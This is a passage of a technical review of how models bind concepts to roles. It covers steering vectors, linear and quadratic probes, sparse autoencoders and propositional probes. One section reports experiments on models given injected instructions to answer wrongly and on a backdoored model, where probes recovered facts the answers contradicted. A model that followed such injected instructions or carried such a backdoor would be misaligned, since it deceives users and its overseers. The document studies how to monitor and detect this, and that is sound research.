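Savietto and colleagues also found that the vectors for two objects were more similar if the objects shared a colour or a shape. This rules out unrelated random vectors for each object, but not vectors formed by multiplying colour and shape vectors. Suppose any two different colours have a cosine of 0.6 and any two different shapes a cosine of 0.5. In a tensor product, two objects that share only a colour then have a cosine of 0.5, two that share only a shape 0.6, and two that share neither 0.3. Subtracting the overall mean would lower these numbers but keep their order.

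Their experiment with single colours is better evidence for addition. They estimated a direction for each of six colours from drawn shapes, then applied the same kind of edit to photographs of one main object, such as a red rose. Edits using class averages made the models report the new colour in 85 to 96% of cases. One colour direction therefore works for objects of many shapes, as we would expect if colour and shape are added. A more direct test would be to make the vector for "red square" by adding a red vector estimated from red objects that aren't squares to a square vector estimated from squares that aren't red. If this sum replaced objects as well as the class average did, addition would be a good description of how the models combine colour and shape.

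Even then, separate tokens, rather than addition, would keep the objects apart. An image has 256 tokens in these models, and different objects mostly occupy different tokens, as tagged words do.

The experiment also doesn't test rebinding, because it replaces one complete object with another. A test of rebinding would have to change a red square and a green circle into a green square and a red circle. Adding the "green" direction and subtracting the "red" direction everywhere would turn the square green, but it would also push the circle away from red, the color it should become. The edit has to add green and subtract red at the square, and do the opposite at the circle.

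### Editing sentences and programs in GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues used their fitted formula to subtract the old pair and add the new one. To replace a filler, they added $W\big((f_{new} - f_{old}) \otimes r\big)$, the same kind of difference that Zhang and McCoy used for analogies. To move a filler to another role, they added $W\big(f \otimes (r_{new} - r_{old})\big)$. They tested 31 types of edit in GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. An edit succeeded if the model answered correctly for the changed input. The average accuracy was 90.3%. The table gives some examples.

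| Edit | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8 |
| Change an element of a Python list | 99 |
| Change which function a program calls | 95 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0 |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2 |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8 |

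Most of these are above the average, so some other types must have done clearly worse. But the examples include changes that no ordinary steering vector can make, such as swapping two numbers. In −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 changed the model's answer from −14 to −34, so the model used the edited number in the rest of the calculation.

These edits require more information than ordinary steering, which needs only two sets of example texts. Researchers need the current filler and its role, which come from a parser written for the task, and a vector for each pair, which the fitted formula provides. However, the formula also determines how strong the edit should be, while researchers have to find the strength of a steering vector by trial and error.

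The edits are also much more extensive. In the best-fitting role scheme, the activations of later words contain copies of earlier words. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet.", McCoy and colleagues therefore edit all five tokens from "spy" to the full stop at all 25 layers. This takes at least 125 vectors, because the role of "spy" differs between tokens and the formula differs between layers.

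Editing only the changed word's own token still worked almost as well for replacing a filler, but much less well for changing a role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to use mainly a word's own token for its identity, but several tokens for how the words are arranged. A steering vector applied at one token could change an identity and leave the old arrangement in place at other tokens. A failed role edit at one token is also weak evidence that the role information isn't linear.

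Another experiment tested whether one vector for a given move of an adjective works in different sentences. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth. The positions are the same in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". But in the first sentence the adjective moves from a phrase modifying the subject to the object itself, and in the second it moves from the object to a phrase modifying the object.

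McCoy and colleagues took pairs of sentences and applied each sentence's edit to the other sentence in the pair. Across eight kinds of pair, the matching edits succeeded in 94 to 100% of cases. Of the sixteen mismatched combinations, twelve succeeded in at most 7% of cases. The other four, all with relative clauses, succeeded in 38 to 61%. The derivation predicts the low figures, since a mismatched edit subtracts a word-role pair that isn't there. The higher figures suggest that some roles share part of their code, perhaps because the words are in the same positions.

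Like analogies and patches, these edits would also work if the model had an unrelated vector for every pair.

### Directions that predict and directions that control

In the colour–shape experiment, the attention probe recognized the 36 combinations with 98 to 99.9% accuracy, but adding its directions almost never replaced an object. The average-token probe was less accurate, at 73 to 89%, but its directions worked better in all three models. A probe's high accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its directions will change the model's behaviour.

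A probe's weights can be a poor steering direction, partly because a probe only has to separate two classes. Suppose the first entry of an activation is a concept plus the brightness of the image, and the second entry is the brightness alone. The best probe has the weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry removes the brightness from the first. Steering along these weights also changes the brightness entry, which may have unwanted effects later in the model. If brightness is balanced across the two classes, their means differ only in the first entry, so steering along the difference of means avoids this problem.

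Savietto and colleagues similarly conclude that their probes learned shortcuts that the model doesn't use. Another possible explanation is that their edit was too small to matter. Its size is the token's projection onto the probe's direction, and a direction can separate classes perfectly even if activations vary little along it. Repeating the edit at greater strength would distinguish between the two explanations.

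Binding adds a further reason, which Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate with their hypothetical toxicity monitor. The probe trained on harmless final tokens learns only $Av_{tox}$, the direction for a toxic previous token, and misses $v_{tox}$, the direction for a toxic current one. Subtracting $Av_{tox}$ removes the record of an earlier toxic word, but the current word's toxicity may matter more for what comes next. The best correction probably has the form

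$$\tilde t = t - c_1\,v_{tox} - c_2\,Av_{tox}$$

with different amounts $c_1$ and $c_2$, which we can find only by experiment. The probe isn't wrong here, because both directions really do encode toxicity. They encode it in different roles, and the network uses those roles differently.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found 15 model-concept pairs in which a vector detected the concept well but made the model express it less. The study used Inference-Time Intervention, which selects attention heads by probe accuracy. Reversing the sign of these vectors improved steering by up to 138%. Since one reversal per vector helped, the sign was apparently wrong in most texts, not just in those with a particular arrangement of roles, so binding is an unlikely explanation.

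The sign of the effect can also change from one kind of prompt to another. In one experiment on Qwen2.5, Shu took the interaction vector for "same colour or different colours" and added or subtracted half of it for each text, depending on whether the colours matched. The same intervention shifted the model towards the colour of the person in the question when the possible answers were "orange" and "purple", but away from it when they were "red" and "blue". The effects were tiny, between 0.002 and 0.003 in the model's output scores, and in Llama both were positive.

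Shu explains such reversals by the later layers' sensitivity to the vector. For a small edit, the change in the model's preference $m$ is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \alpha\,\nabla m(h) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla m(h)$ measures how much the preference changes with each entry of the activation. If the rest of the network were linear, the gradient would be constant and adding the vector would shift the preference by the same amount in every text. The rest of the network is nonlinear, so the same vector can have different, even opposite, effects in different texts. A constant vector could therefore, in principle, change a relation that no constant vector can change under a linear readout, but there is no guarantee that the later layers will give the effect the right sign.

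### Which failures are due to binding?

Braun studied why steering vectors work for some behaviours and not for others. The study used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, with one steering vector per dataset. To make each vector, Braun averaged 250 differences in activation, each between an answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't.

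Two properties of the training data predicted how well steering worked. The first was agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and the final vector. The differences pointed in similar directions in the datasets where steering worked best, but were scattered in the worst ones, with some perpendicular to the vector. The second was how well the vector's direction separated the two kinds of answer. Higher values of both went with larger effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Changing the training prompts gave noticeably different vectors but similar results, so a poor choice of prompts is unlikely to be the main cause of steering failures.

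Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Role-dependent changes would also produce low agreement between the examples' vectors. If 60% of the examples go from "cat chases dog" to "dog chases cat" and 40% go the other way, their average cosine with the mean vector is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If each of 250 examples instead has its own two nouns, and all the vectors are perpendicular, the average cosine is about $1/\sqrt{250}$, or 0.06, even when every example swaps the roles the same way.

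But low agreement alone doesn't show that binding is the cause. A behaviour could take several unrelated forms, and questions about personality don't usually involve swapping two participants. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could use the same two nouns throughout and group the examples by which noun has which role. If the differences point in similar directions within each group but in opposite directions between the groups, the problem is binding. If they are scattered within the groups too, something else must be wrong.

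Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to roles. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work which found that irrelevant biases explained much of the variation in how well steering worked from input to input, and that steering some concepts had the opposite of the intended effect. In Savietto and colleagues' tests on photographs, replacing a shape worked in at most 26% of cases, compared with at least 85% for colours when they used class averages. They suspect that drawn shapes are too unlike the shapes of real things.

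The effect of steering also depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared 24 pairs of concepts and found that steering worked best when the model's output layer could easily read the concept from the activation. If only a nonlinear probe could find the concept, adding the difference of means failed. This test of readability measures a vector's direct effect on the next word, so it may miss edits to a tag, which has no effect on the output until an attention head uses it to look something up.

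Finally, an edit may be too weak to do anything. Dawlah and colleagues, who tried to change which participant a model reports as the agent, treat a negative result as uninterpretable unless the edit was strong enough to change the model's behaviour at all. For bound content, researchers also need to check that the edit isn't too strong. The role-averaged "dog" vector does nothing to the subject below a strength of 2 and puts a dog in every role above it. Researchers who look only at the subject could mistake this overwriting for a successful change of role, so they would also have to check that the object is unchanged.

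## Do sparse autoencoders recover bindings?

A linear probe finds only the concepts and roles that researchers train it to find. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it might discover bound pairs that nobody thought to look for.

### Building a dictionary of directions

An SAE is a small network that learns from a large collection of stored activations. It turns each activation $h$ into a list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

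$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{dec}$. These columns form the dictionary, which usually has many more directions than the activation has entries. Training makes $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$ while keeping the number of active latents small. In a top-$k$ SAE, for instance, only the $k$ latents with the highest values stay active. The underlying method is dictionary learning, which treats dense vectors as sparse linear combinations of unknown vectors (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026).

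Sparse autoencoders have two limitations in handling bound content. Each latent is a linear readout with a cut-off, so by itself it can separate only texts that a linear probe could also separate. The decoder only adds directions, so if a network has a dedicated vector for a combination of concepts, the dictionary needs an extra direction for it.

### How many directions?

Suppose a network has $m = 10{,}000$ concepts and stores ordered pairs with the matrix scheme $x + Ay$. A complete dictionary then needs one direction for each concept in each position, or $2m = 20{,}000$ directions. A tensor product with two fixed roles needs the same number.

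The number grows much faster if the network binds concepts to one another, such as "inspiring" to "architecture". Wattenberg and Viégas consider a network that stores a compressed outer product of two vectors. If $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$ and $y = \sum_j b_j v_j$, and $\pi$ is the compression, the code is

$$r = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,\pi(v_i v_j^\top)$$

Every ordered pair of concepts now has its own direction, which makes $m^2$, or 100 million.

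Most of these would be too rare to learn. Suppose each concept occurs in each position with probability $1/m$, independently of the others, and the SAE trains on 500 million activations. A given concept appears about 50,000 times in each position, but a given combination only about five times. If both concepts are ten times rarer than average, each still appears 5,000 times, while their combination has an expected count of 0.05 and will probably never occur. Real concepts aren't independent, so common phrases would appear more often than this and unusual combinations less often.

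### Duplicate and missing features

Wattenberg and Viégas predict two kinds of error from this: the dictionary contains several directions for one concept ("echo features"), and it omits some combinations ("dark matter").

Wattenberg and Viégas, who call their arguments conjectural, cite a catalogue of features that Bricken and colleagues extracted from a small language model as possible evidence of duplication. The catalogue had no single feature for English prepositions, but it had one for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. Binding could produce this pattern, but an SAE with spare latents could also produce it by splitting a common concept into finer versions. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest testing whether one linear transformation maps many features onto their apparent duplicates, in which case the duplicates probably come from binding.

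Separate directions for "cat as subject" and "cat as object" preserve the pairing between the cat and its role. However, nothing in the dictionary links these duplicates, so a researcher who finds one may not know that the other exists.

### A transformer with a known binding circuit

Knowing what a network contains makes it easier to find out what an SAE misses. The 2026 study *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer and worked out how it binds entities to attributes. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a project member's write-up of what appears to be the same study, gives the details.

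Each prompt lists five to eight facts, such as "Alice lives-in Paris", with a comma after each. It then gives a relation and then an entity, and the model has to supply the missing word. The relation comes first so that the model can't answer by continuing a repeated phrase. The model answered every test prompt correctly.

At each comma, one head in the first layer writes an address, which identifies the fact's entity and relation. The other head writes the payload, which is the answer. The second layer compares the question's address with the address at every comma and retrieves the payload from the one that matches. The address is almost exactly a sum:

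$$\text{address}(e, r) \approx \mu + u_e + v_r$$

This formula explains 99.8% of the variation among the 1,000 possible addresses. The model also uses the address. Copying the correct address to the wrong comma left the model favoring neither of the two facts over the other. Corrupting the original address as well made it output the wrong comma's payload.

They then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, about eight active at a time. The SAEs reproduced more than 99% of the variation in the activations, and the model kept its full accuracy when it ran on the reconstructions. To see whether the latents matched the circuit's variables, the researchers took the best latent for each value and averaged their F1 scores.

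| Content | Where | Linear probe accuracy | Best latent, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | Residual stream | 100% | 0.958 |
| Full address | Residual stream | 100% | 0.195 |
| Entity in the address | Output of the address head | 100% | 0.585 |
| Relation in the address | Output of the address head | 100% | 0.778 |

The lowest score is less of a failure than it looks. Because the address is a sum, the natural dictionary has one direction per entity and one per relation, but none for a full address. Suppose the 1,000 addresses combine 100 entities with ten relations. A perfect latent for "Alice" is then active for all ten of Alice's addresses. As a detector of just one of them, it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, which gives

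$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18$$

So a perfect dictionary of entities and relations would score about as low as the real one did. Only the scores of 0.585 and 0.778 show that the real dictionary failed, since a perfect one would have scored 1 on both.

The SAE may have been allowed to use too many latents. Two are enough to describe an address at the address head's output, but the SAE could use about eight, and its training did not penalize spreading an entity over several of them. The problem may also lie in the encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* finds a systematic gap between SAEs, which compute the latents in one fixed step, and older methods that search for the best sparse code separately for each activation. Running such a search with the SAE's existing dictionary would show whether the entity directions were missing from the dictionary or the encoder failed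 to pick them out.

The write-up describes the result as only a partial example of the dark matter concern, because the information was easy to find for anyone who knew which variables to probe.

### Order in the strength of a latent

Both predicted errors depend on a concept getting a new direction when it takes a new role. *Order by Scale* reports a small attention-only transformer that instead stores the order of two inputs in their relative strengths, so "cat, dog" might be $v_{cat} + 0.5\,v_{dog}$ and "dog, cat" might be $0.5\,v_{cat} + v_{dog}$. This resembles the onion codes of recurrent networks. An SAE needs only $m$ directions for such a code, and it activates the same two latents for both orders. A researcher who records only which latents are active loses the order, which the SAE keeps in how strongly each latent activates.

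*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on a model of this kind. In one SAE, a single latent's value had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was smaller than 0.004 in magnitude. Rescaling that latent swapped 49.8% of the model's outputs, and 77.8% of those where the latent was active. Rescaling changes each activation in proportion to the latent's current value, unlike adding a fixed steering vector.

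### Autoencoders built from tensor products

Zhang and McCoy compared three kinds of SAE on their template sentences, which contain 159 different bound pairs. The first kind was an ordinary top-$k$ SAE. The second was supervised: it had one latent per pair and an extra training loss that rewarded it for activating the right three. The third needed no SAE training, because they computed its weights from the fitted tensor product formula. For filler $f$ in role $j$, the encoder weights are

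$$w_{f,j} = (W^{+})^\top (u_j \otimes f)$$

This is one row of the probe they derived from the same formula. The decoder is the pseudoinverse of the encoder.

$R^2$ measures reconstruction, and "feature quality" measures the latents. Feature quality is the probability that a latent is more active for a sentence that contains its pair than for one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. The latents of a top-$k$ SAE have no labels, so each was assigned the pair it matched best in the training data. The table shows $R^2$, followed by feature quality in per cent.

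| Model | Top-$k$ | Supervised | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980 / 72.5 | 0.968 / 99.99 | 0.929 / 99.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989 / 92.6 | 0.987 / 97.3 | 0.968 / 99.98 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979 / 80.8 | 0.965 / 99.4 | 0.916 / 99.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 / 94.1 | 0.998 / 99.8 | 0.993 / 94.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.984 / 94.0 | 0.989 / 99.9 | 0.982 / 99.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990 / 97.9 | 0.991 / 99.5 | 0.985 / 99.9 |

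In the three embedding models, the top-$k$ SAEs had the best reconstruction and the worst quality. This is possible because reconstruction depends only on the sum of the active directions, not on how the SAE divides it up. For example, with two subjects, "actor" and "chef", and two verbs, "see" and "help", an SAE could have a latent for each word in its role and activate two per sentence. It could also have a latent for each combination, such as "actor sees", and activate only one, which the pressure for sparsity favours. Both dictionaries have four latents and reconstruct all four sentences perfectly. But as a detector of "actor as subject", the "actor sees" latent misses half of the relevant sentences, so its quality is 75%.

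Quality is limited too, because it is an average over latents and doesn't show whether every pair has a latent. The top-$k$ SAEs had 1,024 to 4,096 latents for 159 pairs, so they could in principle score well with many latents for some pairs and none for others.

The high $R^2$ values also don't confirm that the activations are sums of bound pairs. For the three language models, the tensor product formula reproduced only 64 to 74% of the variation, yet the SAEs constructed from it reproduced 98 to 99%. The formula's only input is the words, whereas the SAE's input is the activation itself, and its latents can take any positive value. If each latent always had the same value when its pair was present, the SAE could do no better than a sum of bound pairs. Its latents must therefore vary with the other words in the sentence, and treating them as on or off would lose the extra variation that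 the SAE reproduces.

The supervised and constructed SAEs show that a good dictionary of bound pairs exists for these sentences. Both were given the words and roles, so they don't show that an SAE would find this dictionary without them. The constructed SAE solves the problem of unlinked duplicates because its latents for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" use the same filler vector and differ only in the unbinding vector.

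### Adding products to the decoder

Other researchers have changed the SAE itself. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the linear encoder but let the decoder multiply latents:

$$\hat h = b + Az + \lambda_2\,B(z \otimes z) + \lambda_3\,\Gamma(z \otimes z \otimes z)$$

The second term contains the product of every pair of latents. This lets the latents for "star" and "coffee" jointly add a direction for "Starbucks" that neither adds alone, so the dictionary doesn't need a separate latent for the company. A low-rank restriction limits the added parameters to about 3% of the SAE's weights on GPT-2 Small.

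On four models with up to about 2 billion parameters, reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary SAEs, and classifiers that used a single latent improved by 8% on average. The gains were above 10 points on GPT-2 Small but only 0.7 to 4.7 points on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. The classifiers were tested on properties like topic, sentiment or language, which don't depend on who fills which role.

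Koromilas and colleagues argue that the products capture composition rather than co-occurrence, because the strength of an interaction hardly correlates with how often its two latents are active together (0.06). For the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents, the correlation is 0.82. But covariance measures joint activity almost by definition, and random interaction weights would presumably also have a correlation near zero. In a more direct test, a language model rated how well 70,000 interactions matched the combined meaning of their latents, and it scored 12% of them above 0.9. The steering experiment is less informative about products, because it added the two latents' ordinary directions and left out the interaction.

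The products are also symmetric. Multiplying the "cat" and "dog" latents gives the same number whichever animal is chasing the other, so multiplication can represent who does what only if the latents are already specific to roles.

### Quadratic latents

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) puts the products in the encoder instead. Each latent is a quadratic readout, $z_i = h^\top Q_i h$, and the autoencoder reconstructs $hh^\top$, the table of all products of two entries of $h$, rather than $h$ itself. Such a latent can in principle detect anything a quadratic probe can, including whether subject and object are the same.

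The simplest version, a single squared projection, loses the sign. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that these latents respond identically to $h$ and $-h$. For bound content this can erase word order. In the toy code, the readout with weights

$$D = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

gives 2 for "cat chases dog" and −2 for "dog chases cat", and both squares are 4. Multiplying the readout by the sum of all four entries, which is 2 for both sentences, gives 4 and −4. This product is a difference of two squares, so a latent that combines several squares can still tell the sentences apart.

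On Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, latents that combined several squares reconstructed activations better than single squares did. Dooms and colleagues give examples that concern the meaning and context of single tokens, such as years, references to the USA, or "de" in names, rather than roles in a sentence. They leave causal tests to future work. Individual latents also depended on the training settings. They agreed by 15 to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, while the overall subspace agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. A latent that seems to represent a relation in one autoencoder may therefore have no counterpart in another.

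### One latent per relation

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use labeled relations instead of trying to discover relations without labels. They first train an ordinary SAE on GPT-2's activations, then reserve one latent for each relation on a fixed list, such as birth city, and train it to be active when a question is about that relation. With six relations, switching from one relation's latent to another's changed the model's answer as intended in 94.8% of cases. On questions that combine two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", these swaps succeeded four times as often as with an ordinary SAE.

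These latents represent the relation but not which person has which role in it. If the classmate and mentor latents were both active at one token, they would not distinguish "the classmate of the mentor" from "the mentor of the classmate". Yang and colleagues also caution that the one-to-one match between relations and latents comes from the supervised training and may not reflect how GPT-2 organizes the information.

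## Which methods read out whole propositions?

The probes and latents described so far each detect one item, such as "Peru is mentioned" or "the actor is the subject". A proposition such as "Greg lives in Peru" combines several items, which a transformer may store at different tokens. Some newer methods combine these items and output complete propositions.

### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, combine linear probes with a comparison of binding IDs, the tags that mark which words belong together. They used Tulu-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 entries. Each of their texts describes two people and gives each a country, an occupation and a favourite food, which makes six propositions. The algorithm has three steps:

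1. Run four linear probes on every token, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe outputs the word with the highest score, or nothing if all scores are below a threshold.
2. For each country, occupation or food, compute how well its tag matches the tag of each name, and choose the name with the best match.
3. Output the pair as a proposition. The category determines the relation, so a country always gives "lives in".

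The second step uses a similarity between two activations $x$ and $y$:

$$d(x, y) = x^\top U S^2 U^\top y$$

The 50 columns of $U$ span the subspace that contains the tags, and the diagonal matrix $S$ weights the columns. This has the same form as the product $x^\top M y$ that attention heads compute.

Take the text "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy." The name probe finds Greg and Laura, and the country probe finds Peru and Italy. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the subspace has a single dimension with weight 1, in which the first person's words have the tag +1 and the second person's have −1. The similarities are then:

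| | Greg (+1) | Laura (−1) | Chosen name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru (+1) | 1 | −1 | Greg |
| Italy (−1) | −1 | 1 | Laura |

The method outputs LivesIn(Greg, Peru) and LivesIn(Laura, Italy). The real similarities also group the words correctly in "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", so the method doesn't just pair words from the same sentence.

### Finding the matching subspace

To find $U$ and $S$, Feng and colleagues start with texts about two people in two countries, followed by a question about one of the people. They move both names' tags to their midpoint and do the same for the countries, which removes the information about who lives where. Then they add a small vector $x$ to a name's activation and another, $y$, to the activation of that person's country. $F(x, y)$ is the average probability that the model assigns to the right country.

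Changing only one of the two tags can't restore the link, because a match takes two tags. For small changes, the effect should therefore come from products of an entry of $x$ and an entry of $y$:

$$F(x, y) \approx F(0, 0) + x^\top H y, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}$$

A singular value decomposition, $H = USV^\top$, ranks the directions by how strongly they affect the answer, and Feng and colleagues keep the top 50. The columns of $U$ are the directions for names, and those of $V$ are the directions for attributes. The similarity uses $U$ for both names and attributes because the researchers think that the two kinds of tag are the same around layer 15 and only diverge later.

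They then tested whether the model uses this subspace. In texts about three people, they swapped the parts of two names' activations that lie in the subspace, and the model swapped the two people's countries. This worked for every pair of people, although $H$ came from texts about only two. Swapping in random subspaces failed, and a subspace trained directly to produce such swaps in two-person texts didn't work for the second and third person.

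### Stories, translations and unfaithful answers

Feng and colleagues trained the word probes on template sentences. They tested the whole method on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they prompted the model with questions about each person.

They scored both methods by the Jaccard index, the number of correct propositions divided by the number of distinct propositions in the output and the true list combined. If the output gives one of six attributes to the wrong person, the index is 5/7, or 0.71. The table shows the Jaccard index, followed by the percentage of texts with a completely correct list.

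| Text | Propositional probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.99 / 97% | 1.00 / 100% |
| Story | 0.90 / 55% | 0.98 / 93% |
| Spanish story | 0.78 / 26% | 0.78 / 40% |
| Template, injected instruction | 0.99 / 98% | 0.49 / 7% |
| Story, injected instruction | 0.90 / 55% | 0.48 / 4% |
| Spanish story, injected instruction | 0.76 / 24% | 0.51 / 6% |
| Spanish story, backdoored model | 0.68 / 9% | 0.00 / 0% |

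A method can fail at binding and still score well above zero on the index. One that recognizes every word but pairs them at random scores about 0.36, and one that gives every attribute to the same person scores 0.33. When Feng and colleagues replaced their subspace with a random one, the index on template texts was 0.33, so the matching step no longer worked at all.

Most mistakes on stories probably come from failing to recognize words rather than failing to match them. If errors in the four categories were independent, all the words would be right in 68% of stories and 35% of Spanish ones, not far above the share of completely correct lists.

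The last four rows of the table cover two settings in which the model's answers contradict the text. In one, an instruction before the text tells the model to answer wrongly. In the other, the researchers had fine-tuned the model to answer wrongly under a particular condition (a backdoor). In a third setting, they asked the model about the genders of people in stereotyped occupations. The probes were biased too, but less than the model's answers, so the stereotype seems to affect both how the model links words and how it uses those links.

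In all three settings, the activations represented the pairings more faithfully than the answers did. But the probes recover what the text states, which may not be what the model represents as true. Anyone with the text could also give it to an uncompromised model.

With three people, the similarity used for matching didn't clearly separate the second from the third, even though swaps in the same subspace worked. The method also relies partly on order. When a text introduced Alice and Bob and then gave Bob's country before Alice's, only 44% of the lists were right. Random matching would give 25%, and matching purely by order would give 0%. Allowing each name only one country raised the figure to 76%, but that rule wouldn't suit facts that can have several answers, such as which foods a person likes.

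The method also can't express some propositions. The category of the attribute fixes the relation, so for "Greg avoids Peru" the method would probably output that Greg lives in Peru. And because $d(x, y) = d(y, x)$, the similarity could link "model" and "user" to the same act of deceiving but not show which one is the deceiver. Telling them apart would take separate tags or probes for agent and patient.

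### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, translate activations into a vector symbolic code of their own design and do the unbinding there. They use Gayler's elementwise multiplication and give each of 2,996 concepts a random ±1 vector with 4,096 entries. The code for "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to peso" is

$$y = \mathrm{sign}(\phi_{Denmark} \odot \phi_{krone} + \phi_{Mexico} \odot \phi_{peso})$$

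where the sign function turns every entry back into +1 or −1.

The language model receives the analogy without its last word. The method takes the activations at the final token from the second half of the layers, groups them into five clusters, and adds up the cluster averages. A small neural network with 55 to 71 million weights then maps this sum to the code $y$, which includes the missing word. Multiplying the network's output by $\phi_{Mexico}$ should give a noisy version of $\phi_{peso}$.

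They trained this network on analogies written with colons and equals signs, and tested it on analogies written out in words. Across six language models, the probe's first choice was the missing word in 83% of cases on average, ranging from 69% for GPT-2 to 89% for Llama 3.1. The language models predicted that word first in only 35% of cases. With shuffled activations, the probe's accuracy fell to 8%. On arithmetic analogies, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", the probe found no concept in about 90% of cases in the two models examined.

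A second task used questions about Wikipedia passages. When Llama 3.1 answered wrongly, the concepts the probe found after the answer were less related to the question than those it found before. But the encoding for this task was a plain sum of concepts, without binding, so the result doesn't show whether the probe can recover who did what.

Much of the structure in the analogy task comes from the decoder. The researchers chose elementwise multiplication and trained the network to produce it, so a good result doesn't show that the language model binds in this way. Putting the output back into the language model, as is done with fitted tensor products, would be a stricter test. Bronzini and colleagues note that they can't do this because their translation only works in one direction.

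The decoder may also supply the answer. The training and test analogies use the same word pairs, so the decoder could learn that Mexico goes with peso and add "peso" whenever it detects Mexico in an analogy about currencies. The gap between 83% and 35% could then reflect pairs the decoder memorized rather than information that the language models encode but don't output. Shuffling the activations doesn't settle this, because it also destroys the information about Mexico. Leaving some countries' currencies out of the decoder's training data would settle it.

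The researchers also chose which concept to unbind by comparing the results with the words of the analogy, including the correct answer. This probably had little effect, since they chose the obvious concept (Mexico, in the example) in 80% of cases.

### Fitted formulas and pairwise probes

Fitted tensor products also yield propositions, because the probes that Zhang and McCoy derive from them can read the fillers of all the roles.

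Researchers can also train a probe with this structure directly, as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) does for the model trained on Othello moves. Ordinary linear probes need 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. The tensor product probe instead learns vectors for the squares (the roles) and the states (the fillers), and reads the board by unbinding. Low-dimensional vectors are enough to reconstruct the board, so the 192 directions are not independent.

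A quadratic probe on two activations can test whether they belong together, as the similarity between names and countries does. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) trained such probes to tell whether two patches of an image show the same object. From the middle layers of the vision model DINOv2 onward, they were more accurate than linear probes. They also did better than assigning each patch to an object and then comparing the assignments. A quadratic probe outputs only "same" or "different", so other probes have to identify the objects.

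### Descriptions in ordinary language

Natural language can express any proposition, including negated and nested ones. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of a language model to answer questions about activations. They insert each activation $v$ at a placeholder token after the second layer, scaled to the length of the vector $h$ already there:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

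The oracle learns from about a million training examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the activations. On three of four auditing tasks, such as finding a word a model was trained to keep secret, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method they were compared with.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The verbalizer describes an activation in words, without being asked a question about it, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error, and the trained pairs reproduce 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

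Both kinds of decoder produce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about specific details. For example, the description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Decoders may therefore be unreliable on bound content, because a description that swaps the deceiver and the deceived also gets the theme right and the details wrong.

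They suggest two ways to check whether a claim is true. True claims are more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. The second check is too noisy to settle individual claims, but researchers could adapt it to test binding directly. They could give the reconstructor both "the model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model", and see which sentence produces a reconstruction closer to the real activation.

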